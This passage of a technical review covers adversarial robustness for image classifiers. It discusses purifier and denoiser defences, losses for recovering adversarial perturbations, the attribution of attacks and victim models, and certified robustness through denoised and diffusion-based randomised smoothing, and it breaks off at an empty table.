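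Naseer and colleagues generate attacks throughout training, but they compute them on the VGG network and not through their purifier, NRP, so the training does not search for NRP's own weaknesses. In one defence-aware test, the attacker trained a similar purifier and transferred attacks from it. These attacks succeeded between 16.1% and 29.7% of the time against six classifiers, but the attacker never had NRP's actual weights.

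A second test added random noise before purification and included NRP in a ten-step targeted PGD attack. Accuracy was about 63% at 16/255. This probably overstates the defence's robustness, because the attack used an approximate gradient for NRP even though NRP is a neural network whose exact gradient can be computed. Ten steps is also few for attacking a defence with random noise, and the paper describes no averaging over that noise.

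The difference between an exact and an approximate gradient can be very large, as Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, found with their own denoiser. It uses Liao and colleagues' U-net but a different loss. For the predicted class, they multiply each feature map in the last convolutional layer by the weight that the classifier gives it:

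φₖ(x) = wₖ · fₖ(x)

Here fₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ is its weight. The denoiser is trained to minimise the distance between these weighted maps for the clean and denoised images. This loss falls between the feature loss and the logit loss, because errors in features that matter little to the predicted class count for less. A variant that matches the features and the weights separately did slightly better. Like Naseer and colleagues, they generate training attacks by maximising the same distance that the denoiser minimises, and they add a term to preserve realistic texture.

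With Zhou and colleagues' denoiser, the classifier's error rate was 12.79% against defence-unaware PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.87% with Liao and colleagues' method. This comparison overstates the new loss's advantage because Zhou and colleagues trained the older denoiser only on Carlini–Wagner attacks. Their ablation is a fairer test, and in it a version trained on squared pixel error and the texture term protected the classifier much less well.

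When the attacker knew about the denoiser but used an approximate gradient, 20 steps of PGD produced an error rate of 51.25%. With full access to both the denoiser and the classifier, PGD raised the error rate to 95.18%, compared with 98.13% for the older method. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that full access destroys the protection. Measuring error in a more relevant feature space made little difference when the attacker could use the whole system's gradient.

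### Guided denoisers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses the classifier's features to decide what a purifier should preserve. *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which describes a diffusion purifier, measures distance in the classifier's feature space because images that are close in pixels can still receive different labels. Chen and Lu instead train their purifier on pixel error alone, although they treat preserving the label as a requirement separate from similarity, on both attacked and clean images. Their purifier preserves images much better than diffusion purifiers do, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 34.80 decibels on ImageNet against 25.50 for a standard diffusion purifier. However, they deliberately test it under attacks that do not take the purifier into account, so its results cannot be compared directly with those of defence-aware tests.

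Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, apply feature guidance to the image encoders of models that handle both pictures and text. Their U-net removes Gaussian noise, and its loss combines pixel error with the angle between the clean and denoised features:

1 − cos(h(D(x + n)), h(x)) + λ‖D(x + n) − x‖

where n is random noise and h is now the output of a fixed encoder. A second small network refines the features afterwards. By averaging the features over many noisy copies of an image, Xia and colleagues can prove that the cosine similarity to the clean features stays above 0.5 for every perturbation up to a certain length. With the two networks added, the average guaranteed length for the CLIP encoder rose from 0.101 to 0.455. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the feature loss, because without the two networks there was no denoiser at all.

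They then attacked the denoiser, the second network and the encoder together. Under the stronger of two attacks, 98.0% of CLIP's features stayed above the similarity threshold at a perturbation length of 2, but only 58.2% did at length 4 and 5.4% at length 8. By comparison, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 gives a length of about 6. The threshold applies to the similarity between features, and a similarity of 0.5 does not by itself guarantee the same label.

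The best evidence that classifier guidance can help against an attacker who knows about the defence comes from *AMRM-Pure*. Its purifier uses a network that hides patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. Adversarial perturbations disturb the relationships between patches and make the reconstruction worse, so the purifier adjusts the image in small gradient steps to reduce the reconstruction error. A second version adds fine-tuning with the classifier's loss on attacks computed against the purifier and classifier together, which the earlier denoisers' training did not include.

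The table compares the two versions under 200-step defence-aware PGD at 8/255. Both use MaskDiT, a diffusion-based reconstruction network. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Clean, original | Clean, fine-tuned | Attacked, original | Attacked, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.03% | 93.11% | 50.57% | 62.13% |
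| CIFAR-100 | 70.03% | 69.87% | 24.39% | 29.91% |
| SVHN | 94.91% | 95.39% | 46.57% | 55.90% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack by 5.5 to 11.6 points and barely affected clean accuracy. With a simpler reconstruction network, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose less, from 40.53% to 45.15%. Because the loss and the training attacks were introduced together, their effects cannot be separated in this comparison.

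These figures come from 512 test images per dataset and are not guarantees. They also depend heavily on the attack. The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 system scored 75.83% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, but only 62.13% under PGD with averaged gradients. A better attack on the purification steps could lower that score further.

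## How can a denoiser recover the perturbation itself?

A denoiser is more likely to recover a working perturbation if its training loss also measures how the estimated perturbation affects a classifier. Gong and colleagues designed such a loss in 2022. Compared with training on pixel error alone, it raised adversarial alignment from 71.97% to 80.43% and benign alignment from 42.80% to 85.71% on their main test set.

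### A loss with two alignment terms

Liao and colleagues' denoiser learns to reproduce the classifier's response to the clean image. Nothing in its loss depends on whether the part it removes would still work as an attack. Gong and colleagues add that requirement. As before, the denoised image is x + r, and adding the perturbation estimate to the clean image gives x' − r. If f(x) is the guide classifier's list of class probabilities for x, their loss for one training pair is

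‖D(x') − x‖₁ + λ · [CE(f(x + r), f(x)) + CE(f(x' − r), f(x'))]

CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of class probabilities matches another. The first cross-entropy term aligns the guide's predictions for the denoised image with its predictions for the clean one, and the second does the same for the estimated and real adversarial images. λ sets the weight of these terms relative to pixel error. Training requires pairs of clean and attacked images but no true labels, because the targets are the guide's own predictions.

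The clean term alone can miss an error that disables the estimated perturbation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier's score is 1 − max(0, u), where u is the input to a single hidden unit, and that a positive score gives the right label. The clean image has u = −1, so the unit is off and the score is 1. The attack raises u by 2.5 to 1.5, and the score falls to −0.5. Now suppose the denoiser's error r adds 0.8 to u:

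| Image | u | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, x | −1 | 1 | Right |
| Denoised, x + r | −0.2 | 1 | Right |
| Adversarial, x' | 1.5 | −0.5 | Wrong |
| Estimated adversarial, x' − r | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

The denoised image has exactly the clean score, so the clean term does not penalise r. But the estimated perturbation no longer fools the classifier. Only the second term penalises this error, because the hidden unit is active at the adversarial image.

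The second term isn't enough either. A denoiser could satisfy it by removing just enough of a strong attack to reproduce the wrong label, while still leaving the prediction wrong. The pixel term is needed because many very different images have the same class probabilities.

### Cropping, padding and CutMix

Gong and colleagues also train on transformed copies of each pair, applying the same transformation to both images. They prefer spatial transformations, which move or cut the perturbation along with the picture, because blurring or recolouring would alter the perturbation that the denoiser is supposed to learn. They tried rotation, translation, cropping with padding, cutout (which blanks out a region) and CutMix (which pastes in a rectangle from another picture). Cropping with padding and CutMix improved both pixel error and alignment, and the two together worked better than either alone.

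The pixel term uses every transformed pair. The alignment terms use a transformed pair only if the guide's labels stay the same for both images:

F(t(x)) = F(x) and F(t(x')) = F(x')

where F is the guide's predicted label. A crop can remove the object that determined the label, and a CutMix rectangle can introduce a new one. A transformation can also destroy the attack. In that case, the adversarial term would train the denoiser to reproduce a perturbation that has no effect.

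The filter matters more than the transformations. With no transformations in the alignment terms, adversarial alignment was 79.99%, close to the final method's 80.43%. With all transformations and no filter, it fell to 75.92%, and pixel error rose from 13.04 to 15.52.

### The main experiment

Gong and colleagues used FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack to perturb ImageNet images against five victim classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG16, VGG19 and Inception v3. They collected 3,000 successful attacks for each of the 15 combinations of attack and classifier, then used 37,500 of these 45,000 images for training and 7,500 for validation. The test set contained another 28,000 images made with the same attacks and classifiers. The attack strength ε ranged from 1/255 to just under 20/255 for FGSM and to just under 40/255 for PGD.

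The denoiser has the architecture of DnCNN, Zhang and colleagues' network for Gaussian noise, and the guide is VGG19. Gong and colleagues compared the method with two baselines that use the same architecture, a pixel-guided denoiser and denoised smoothing. They describe denoised smoothing as combining reconstruction error with alignment on the clean side only. One pass through the training data took 850 seconds for the pixel-guided denoiser and 2,098 seconds for the new method, so the maximum of 300 passes would take about three and seven days respectively.

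| | Pixel-guided | Denoised smoothing | Gong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| Benign alignment | 42.80% | 86.64% | 85.71% |
| Adversarial alignment | 71.97% | 72.47% | 80.43% |
| Logit distance, denoised to clean | 47.81 | 37.21 | 37.07 |
| Logit distance, estimated to real adversarial | 115.09 | 150.02 | 78.21 |

Denoised smoothing restores predictions slightly more often than the new method, but its perturbation estimates are hardly better than those of the pixel-guided denoiser. By logit distance they are worse (150.02 against 115.09). Training the denoiser to restore the clean prediction therefore did little to help it recover the perturbation, even though both tasks depend on the same residual.

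The comparison does not isolate the effect of the adversarial term, because the new method also uses transformed images. Transformations alone seem to contribute little, since adversarial alignment was only 73.37% when λ was zero. An experiment that kept the transformations and removed only the adversarial term would show that term's effect, but Gong and colleagues do not report one.

The new method is much better at restoring predictions than at recovering perturbations. Compared with the pixel-guided denoiser, it eliminates 75% of the failures in benign alignment but only 30% of those in adversarial alignment. About one in five estimated perturbations still fails to reproduce the victim model's wrong label.

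### The weight λ and the guide classifier

Even a small weight on the alignment terms has a large effect:

| λ | Pixel error | Benign alignment | Adversarial alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.92 | 47.61% | 73.37% |
| 0.0125 | 12.79 | 81.00% | 78.25% |
| 0.025 | 13.04 | 85.71% | 80.43% |
| 0.05 | 14.85 | 85.56% | 79.94% |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.0125 produces most of the gain and most of the added pixel error. Above 0.025, pixel error keeps rising but alignment stops improving. With λ at zero, the denoiser still does slightly better than the pixel-guided baseline on all three measures, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the transformations.

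Replacing VGG19 with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the guide changed little, with benign alignment at 84.33% and adversarial alignment at 79.94%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a much worse guide. Pixel error fell to 10.09, but benign alignment dropped to 57.88% and adversarial alignment to 71.02%.

Gong and colleagues attribute the poor results with a robust classifier as the guide to its lower accuracy on ordinary images. Another likely cause is that the robust guide responds too weakly to the perturbations. If an attack on VGG16 barely changes the guide's output, then f(x') is nearly the same as f(x), and both alignment terms are small even when the denoiser leaves the perturbation in place. The results fit this explanation because they are closer to those for λ = 0 than to those with an ordinary guide. A robust guide might still work well for attacks computed against robust classifiers,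 but the experiment did not test this.

### Saliency maps

An investigator may also want to know which part of the picture the attack exploited. Gong and colleagues look for it with Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that contribute most to a classifier's score for a chosen class. In one example, the attack makes the classifier label a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, as a "shower curtain". The researchers draw maps for both classes on the clean and adversarial images, then compare them with maps for the two estimated images.

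Intersection over union measures agreement as the area that two highlighted regions share divided by the total area they cover. Over the test set, the new method's scores concentrate more at high values than either baseline's. Gong and colleagues present the scores as distributions, without an average that would show the size of the improvement. The scores are also not fully independent evidence, because Grad-CAM uses the classifier's own features and gradients, and images that the classifier treats alike will tend to have similar maps.

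Gong and colleagues also use the saliency maps to detect attacks. They compute the map for the predicted class before and after denoising and flag the image if the two maps differ greatly. In a preliminary test, this method worked better with their denoiser than with denoised smoothing.

### Attacking the image back to its true class

Gong and colleagues' second PGD attack, which pushed adversarial images back towards their true classes, restored predictions without recovering the perturbation. They also ran their own denoiser on the same images. These come from a separate test set of PGD attacks, so the results should be compared only with one another:

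| Method | Pixel error | Benign alignment | Adversarial alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD back, 10 steps, limit 10/255 | 22.67 | 82.60% | 7.20% |
| PGD back, 10 steps, limit 20/255 | 27.63 | 96.20% | 6.20% |
| PGD back, 20 steps, limit 20/255 | 27.53 | 99.80% | 4.80% |
| Gong and colleagues' denoiser | 11.73 | 83.20% | 97.40% |

The methods in the first and last rows have nearly the same benign alignment, but their adversarial alignment differs by 90 points. Someone who measured only restored predictions would consider them equivalent.

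The distances also show that the second attack does not retrace the first. Let c be the change it makes. The squared distance to the clean image is then

‖δ + c‖² = ‖δ‖² + 2δ·c + ‖c‖²

The average distance from the original image was 20.60 before the second attack and 22.67 after the one limited to 10/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change within that limit to a 224 × 224 colour image has a length of at most 15.2. For an image with these average distances, the second attack's change c could therefore reverse at most about a sixth of the original perturbation δ. The attack restored the true class without returning the image to the original.

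Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, turn the same idea into a usable defence by removing the need to know the true class. They attack the image again to lower the classifier's confidence in its current label and stop when the label changes. This often leads back to the original class because many attacks stop just across a decision boundary. Recovering the original class is harder when the first attack ended far from the boundary or targeted a class the classifier had given a low probability.

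The method also doesn't need a preset size limit, but a separate detector must first identify the image as adversarial, because the second attack would cause an error on a clean image. Morimoto and colleagues aim only to recover the label, and the identity above gives no reason to expect the change they add to resemble the original perturbation.

### Results on other attacks

The pixel-guided denoiser's failure is much less general than the main experiment suggests. The table shows Gong and colleagues' results on attacks outside the training set, with the main test for comparison. AutoAttack is the standard collection of attacks mentioned earlier. A feature attack makes an image's internal representation resemble that of a different image. A Wasserstein attack limits how much pixel intensity moves and how far, rather than how much each pixel changes. A smoothed classifier takes a majority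 vote over randomly perturbed copies of an image.

| Attack | Pixel-guided, benign | Pixel-guided, adversarial | New method, benign | New method, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 42.80% | 71.97% | 85.71% | 80.43% |
| AutoAttack | 84.69% | 85.53% | 94.58% | 88.39% |
| Feature attack | 82.90% | 26.97% | 93.25% | 63.48% |
| Wasserstein attack | 92.50% | 35.00% | 97.50% | 37.50% |
| PGD on smoothed classifiers | 68.13% | 58.24% | 76.10% | 61.54% |
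| PGD on CIFAR-10 | 9.90% | 92.55% | 71.80% | 99.55% |
| Defence-aware PGD | 33.20% | 51.21% | 36.29% | 57.11% |

The pixel-guided denoiser restores 84.69% of predictions under AutoAttack and 92.50% under the Wasserstein attack, but only 9.90% under PGD on CIFAR-10. Gong and colleagues do not explain this variation. They describe the Wasserstein attack as harder on the grounds that benign alignment is lower for every method, but their figures show higher benign alignment and lower adversarial alignment than in the main test. They also suggest that training on a narrow range of attacks limits the denoiser, which could explain the poor perturbation estimates but not the well-restored predictions.

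These differences may depend on how far each attack goes past the decision boundary. An attack that stops just past the boundary is easy to undo but hard to reproduce, as in the earlier example of partial removal. The feature and Wasserstein results follow this pattern. The CIFAR-10 results show the reverse, as expected if those attacks went far past the boundary. The AutoAttack results, where both alignments are high, need a different explanation. One of the AutoAttack victims was an adversarially trained classifier, on which a leftover perturbation probably does less harm. Some AutoAttack images may also have failed to fool their victims, which would make both tests easy to pass on those images.

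A smaller experiment shows how sensitive the pixel-guided denoiser is to the details of an attack. Gong and colleagues attacked the same images on the same ResNet-50 with four variants of PGD, changing only the step size and whether the attack began from a random point. The pixel-guided denoiser's pixel error stayed between 5.94 and 5.99, but its benign alignment ranged from 40% to 61%. With the new method, benign alignment stayed between 93% and 95%. The benign alignment of 42.80% is therefore specific to one mixture of attacks, not a general property of pixel-error training.

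Because its attacks are small, the CIFAR-10 test also separates pixel accuracy from a perturbation's effect. At ε = 8/255, a perturbation of a 32 × 32 colour image can have a length of at most 1.74, again assuming values from 0 to 1. Estimating δ as zero, as if there had been no attack, would therefore give a pixel error of at most 1.74, while denoised smoothing's average error was 4.50. Yet its estimates reproduced the wrong label for 89.70% of images. Adversarial alignment can thus be high for an estimate that looks nothing like the real perturbation, so an investigator who wants the perturbation itself also needs a low pixel error. The new method came closer to achieving both, with a pixel error of 1.52 and adversarial alignment of 99.55%.

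Gong and colleagues also tested incomplete attacks by adding 0% to 100% of each perturbation to the clean image. The new method's estimated adversarial images came closer to the real ones than the baselines' did in accuracy, attack success and logits. Denoised smoothing greatly overestimated the perturbation. The pixel-guided denoiser was more accurate in pixels when less than 40% of the perturbation was present, but at 20% its estimates fooled the classifier less often than the real adversarial images did.

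In practice, a denoiser would also receive images that nobody had attacked. On an equal mixture of adversarial, clean and randomly noisy images, the classifier's accuracy was 63.08% without denoising. It rose to 72.45% with the pixel-guided denoiser, 88.26% with denoised smoothing and 89.11% with the new method, although the denoisers had not been trained on random noise.

None of this protects against an attacker who can compute gradients through the denoiser. Under defence-aware PGD at 20/255, the new method restored only 36.29% of predictions, slightly more than the pixel-guided denoiser's 33.20%. Adversarial alignment was 57.11%. An attacker who expects a forensic investigation can therefore weaken the defence and spoil much of the evidence.

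### Inferring how an attack was made

Even without the clean image, an investigator can estimate the perturbation by subtracting the denoised image from the attacked one, x' − D(x'). This estimate may contain clues about the attacker's method. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) used pixel statistics and a filter that isolates fine detail to identify attack parameters.

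Gong and colleagues compare the estimate with a library of known attacks. They first denoise the suspicious image and attack the result with each method in the library. They then pass these new adversarial images through the denoiser and look for the perturbation estimate most similar to the original estimate, measured by cosine similarity. In their example, a PGD attack on AlexNet, which was not in the library, matched PGD on VGG19. The match is plausible because both networks consist of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, but one example is little evidence of how often the method works.

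Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, tested attack identification on a larger scale. They trained a classifier to distinguish clean images from five kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, it was right 57.5% of the time when given only the image and 94.2% of the time when also given the true perturbation. Similarly, the classifiers in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) could identify the attack and its size limit from the true perturbation, but could do so from attacked images only when the perturbation was large.

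Souri and colleagues estimate the perturbation by training a network to reconstruct the clean image and subtracting its output from the adversarial image. Like NRP, the network has no direct connection from input to output that could carry the perturbation through. The loss combines absolute pixel error, the distance between VGG16 features, and the error in a classifier's label for the reconstructed image. A fourth term measures how well a second network identifies the attack from the estimated perturbation and the image together.

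Identification was as accurate with the estimated perturbation as with the true one on CIFAR-10, at 94.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger pictures, accuracy was 85.5% with the estimate and 95.7% with the true perturbation. Classifier guidance helped modestly. Without the feature and label terms, accuracy was 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and 81.9% on Tiny ImageNet.

These scores are weak evidence that the estimate resembles the true perturbation. The identification loss also trains the reconstruction network, which can therefore learn to add patterns to its estimates that make the attacks easier to tell apart. This may have happened on Tiny ImageNet, where the classifier recognised 75.3% of DeepFool attacks from the estimates but only 64.0% from the true perturbations. If the estimates were exact copies, the two scores would be equal.

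Even a classifier built to tell attacks apart confuses some of them. *PRAT* (2023) found most of the confusion among NewtonFool, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which all make very small changes tailored to the image. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022) take a more theoretical approach in *Reverse Engineering ℓₚ attacks*, studying when block-sparse optimisation, which represents a signal with as few groups of components as possible, can recover both the clean signal and the type of attack.

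### Inferring the victim model

An attack can also reveal which classifier the attacker used to compute it. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated attacks on 135 convolutional networks that differed in architecture, filter size, activation function and the share of weights set to zero. They then used a small network to infer these properties from an attack.

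The comparison covers three inputs: the adversarial image, an estimated perturbation and the true perturbation. The estimator is again a DnCNN, trained on both the absolute error of its estimate and the loss for identifying the victim. The table gives average accuracy for victims with the same ResNet9 architecture on CIFAR-10. Each remaining property has three possible values, so guessing would be right a third of the time. NES and Square Attack use only the victim's answers to queries.

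| Attack | Adversarial image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 78.80% | 94.15% | 96.89% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 66.62% | 83.20% | 95.07% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 35.42% | 64.46% | 96.66% |
| NES, 8/255 | 40.80% | 58.85% | 83.33% |
| Square Attack, 8/255 | 38.92% | 44.14% | 44.37% |

The estimated perturbation is always more informative than the image. For FGSM, it is nearly as informative as the true perturbation, while for the Carlini–Wagner attack it closes about half of the gap between the image and the true perturbation. Square Attack searches at random, so even its true perturbation reveals little about the victim model.

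Small perturbations are the hardest to recover. Yao and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet with PGD, limiting the perturbation's total length. At a length of 0.25, accuracy in identifying the victim model's properties was 99.68% using the true perturbation but only 35.68% using the estimate, barely better than guessing. At a length of 1, accuracy using the estimate was 88.81%. The smaller perturbation contained the information, but the estimator failed to separate it from the image.

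Identification also worked poorly on attack types missing from the training set, except when they resembled ones in it. Training on four types together helped with every unseen attack except Square Attack. The victim's properties were also harder to identify when its attacks transferred easily to other classifiers. Yao and colleagues' explanation is that when two networks have nearly the same gradients, an attack on one works on the other, and its perturbation contains little information about which one was attacked.

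Even the exact perturbation may not be enough to identify the attacker. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) describe an attacker by what it believes about the model, which changes it can make and what it wants to achieve. They prove that for a linear model, whatever is assumed about two of these, some choice of the third is consistent with the observed attack.

The simple part of the proof works for any belief about the model and any objective. It assumes that the attacker's size limit measures a perturbation by exactly the effect that the objective rewards. Every perturbation at the limit then has the same effect, so the observed one is as good as any other. Such a tie would be a strange coincidence in practice, but the argument is enough to show that one attack on a linear model cannot identify the attacker without further assumptions.

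Choi and colleagues tested their method on small linear and polynomial models instead of image networks, and gave it both the clean inputs and the exact perturbations. The method found hypothetical attackers that reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly. However, it was often much worse at recovering the attacker's real capabilities, which they scored from 0 (no improvement on the initial guess) to 1 (perfect recovery). On synthetic linear problems, this score fell from 1.00 with two input dimensions to 0.07 with sixteen.

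Attacks on polynomial models reveal more because the models' gradients vary between inputs, so each attack provides different evidence. With sixteen dimensions, Choi and colleagues recovered the attacker's capabilities and objective almost exactly. The attacker's beliefs about the model remained uncertain. With twelve dimensions, the score for these beliefs was 0.46 to 0.48 after 100 attacks and only 0.49 to 0.50 after 5,000.

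A defender may not need to know the attacker's exact beliefs. When Choi and colleagues trained defences against the attackers inferred from those beliefs, the defences achieved 89% to 100% of the improvement possible with full knowledge of the real attacker. But the possible improvement was often small. In the three classification tests of this kind, full knowledge raised the average probability of the true class by only 0.03 to 0.065.

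## Why can denoisers trained on reconstruction error work after random noise is added?

A denoiser trained only on squared error can protect a classifier if the defender first adds heavy random noise to the image. The denoiser then has to remove the kind of noise it was trained on, and the attack is only a small shift in a very noisy image. If the defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions, a theorem limits how much such a shift can affect the vote. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) used this method to raise the guaranteed accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 4% to 33%, for perturbations up to a length of 0.5.

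### Noise, denoise, classify, vote

The procedure for one image has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Denoise the noisy copy.
3. Classify the denoised copy.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and return the label with the most votes.

Without the denoising, this is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee in 2019. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up's. No perturbation shorter than

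R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner. Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian, so Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

The formula comes from the worst case. Adding δ to an image shifts all its noisy copies by δ, which reduces the winner's lead most when the boundaries between the labels are flat and perpendicular to δ. The winner's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two shares are equal when ‖δ‖ = R.

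Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 90% of a picture's noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". The certified radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. A perturbation of length 0.16 leaves "cat" with at least 74% of the votes, and one of length 0.32 could bring the vote to a tie. If "cat" had 99% of the votes before the perturbation, the radius would be 0.58.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates a cautious lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. Salman and colleagues drew 10,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk of error. Even if all 10,000 get the same label, the lower limit on p_A is about 99.93%, which caps the radius at 0.80 for σ = 0.25. Certifying a larger radius requires more copies or, more effectively, stronger noise.

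The guarantee applies to the denoiser and classifier as a single function and does not depend on how the attacker searches. It therefore holds even against an attacker who knows about the defence and has full access to both networks.

Adding random noise also removes the mismatch between a denoiser's low average error on Gaussian noise and an attacker's search for the worst case. In randomised smoothing, the worst-case guarantee depends only on p_A and p_B, which are averages over Gaussian noise, so better performance on random noise directly increases the certified radius. The denoisers don't have to remove δ, and Salman and colleagues say theirs are not meant to.

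The noise can hide the attack because it is much larger. For a 224 × 224 colour image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times that of a perturbation of length 0.5. The noise typically has a component of about 0.25 in the direction of the attack, which is comparable to the attack's length of 0.5.

However, the certified perturbations are small. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over such an image, changes each value by only a third of 1/255, whereas an attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of about 12. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, a length of 0.5 corresponds to about 2.3/255 per value. Certified accuracy at these radii covers far weaker attacks than those used in most of the tests that report measured accuracy.

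### Squared error and the stability loss

Ordinary classifiers tolerate faint Gaussian noise, but σ = 0.25 means a standard deviation of 64/255 in every colour value. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training the classifier on noisy images. Salman and colleagues left the classifier alone and trained a denoiser for each noise level, using two losses. With n for the noise, F(x) for the classifier's label and f(x) for its list of class probabilities, these are

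squared error: the average of ‖D(x + n) − x‖₂²

stability: the average of CE(f(D(x + n)), F(x))

The stability loss trains the denoiser only to make the classifier give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. It resembles the clean-image term in Gong and colleagues' loss, but the inputs contain random noise instead of adversarial perturbations. Replacing the classifier's label for the clean image, F(x), with the true label made little difference.

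The table gives certified accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which is the percentage of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the value shown. When the classifier was "unknown", Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser using other classifiers as stand-ins.

| Radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, classifier unknown | Denoiser, classifier known | Classifier trained on noisy images |
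|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 2% | 19% | 20% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 29% |

Each entry uses the best denoiser and noise level for that radius, so the rise from 4% to 33% is not due to squared error alone. On CIFAR-10, with a known ResNet-110, Salman and colleagues certified more images with denoisers trained on the stability loss than with those trained on squared error, whether or not the latter were then fine-tuned on stability. On ImageNet, training on stability from scratch took too much computation, but fine-tuning on it beat squared error alone whenever the classifier was known, and usually when it was not.

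Denoisers trained only on squared error still did far better than no denoiser. They were also much faster to train, with a DnCNN for CIFAR-10 taking under an hour on squared error and almost ten hours on stability.

Squared error did better in one case, certifying more images at small radii with an unknown CIFAR-10 classifier and σ = 0.50. Salman and colleagues point out that this matters little in practice, because a defender interested in small radii would choose weaker noise, which certifies more images at those radii.

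The stability loss made the pictures look worse. In an example with σ = 1.0, a denoiser fine-tuned on stability left strange artefacts in an image of an elephant, while one trained on squared error did not. Liao and colleagues' logit-guided denoiser showed the same pattern, restoring predictions while increasing pixel error.

Reconstruction training also made the denoiser less dependent on particular guide classifiers. A denoiser trained on stability alone needed many guides to protect an unknown CIFAR-10 classifier, and Salman and colleagues used 14. One guide was enough if the denoiser was first trained on squared error. This is probably because squared error keeps the output close to an ordinary photograph, which most classifiers label correctly, whereas a denoiser trained on stability alone can exploit peculiarities of its guide.

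Salman and colleagues also tested their denoisers on commercial image-labelling services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models they could only query. More images could be certified with a denoiser trained on either loss than without one, and denoisers fine-tuned on stability did as well as or better than those trained on squared error. The test used only 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each, which limits its precision and the size of the radii it could certify.

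### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Two years later, a denoiser with no classifier in its loss did much better than these guided ones. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a publicly available diffusion model with an ordinary classifier, without further training. On ImageNet they certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5. The best earlier result from any method was 57%.

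Diffusion models learn by ordinary denoising. In training, the model receives a mixture

xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · n

in which n is standard Gaussian noise and αₜ shrinks as the step number t rises. To use the model in randomised smoothing, the defender finds the step at which σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ, scales the noisy image by √αₜ and runs the model once.

Most diffusion models predict the noise instead of the clean image, but this is still reconstruction training. If the noise estimate is off by e, solving the equation above for x gives an image that is off by σe, ignoring sign. At a given noise level, the squared error on the image is therefore σ² times the squared error on the noise.

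Part of the improvement came from the classifier. Carlini and colleagues used BEiT, a large transformer that labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly and is much stronger than a ResNet-50. Their CIFAR-10 results allow a fairer comparison because one of the classifiers, a Wide-ResNet, was trained only on CIFAR-10. The table again gives certified accuracy.

| System | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
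|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, known classifier | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Diffusion model and Wide-ResNet | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| The same, classifier fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Diffusion model and vision transformer | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, classifier fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Even with the Wide-ResNet, the unguided diffusion model was 7 to 15 points ahead. Salman and colleagues used a different classifier, a ResNet-110, and Carlini and colleagues drew ten times as many noisy copies per image. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the whole gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate the denoiser's effect.

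A separate experiment does isolate one cause. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10, varying only the noise levels used in training. They then added noise to clean images, denoised them in one step and measured the vision transformer's ordinary accuracy, without an attack or a certificate.

| Noise levels in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
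|---|---|---|---|
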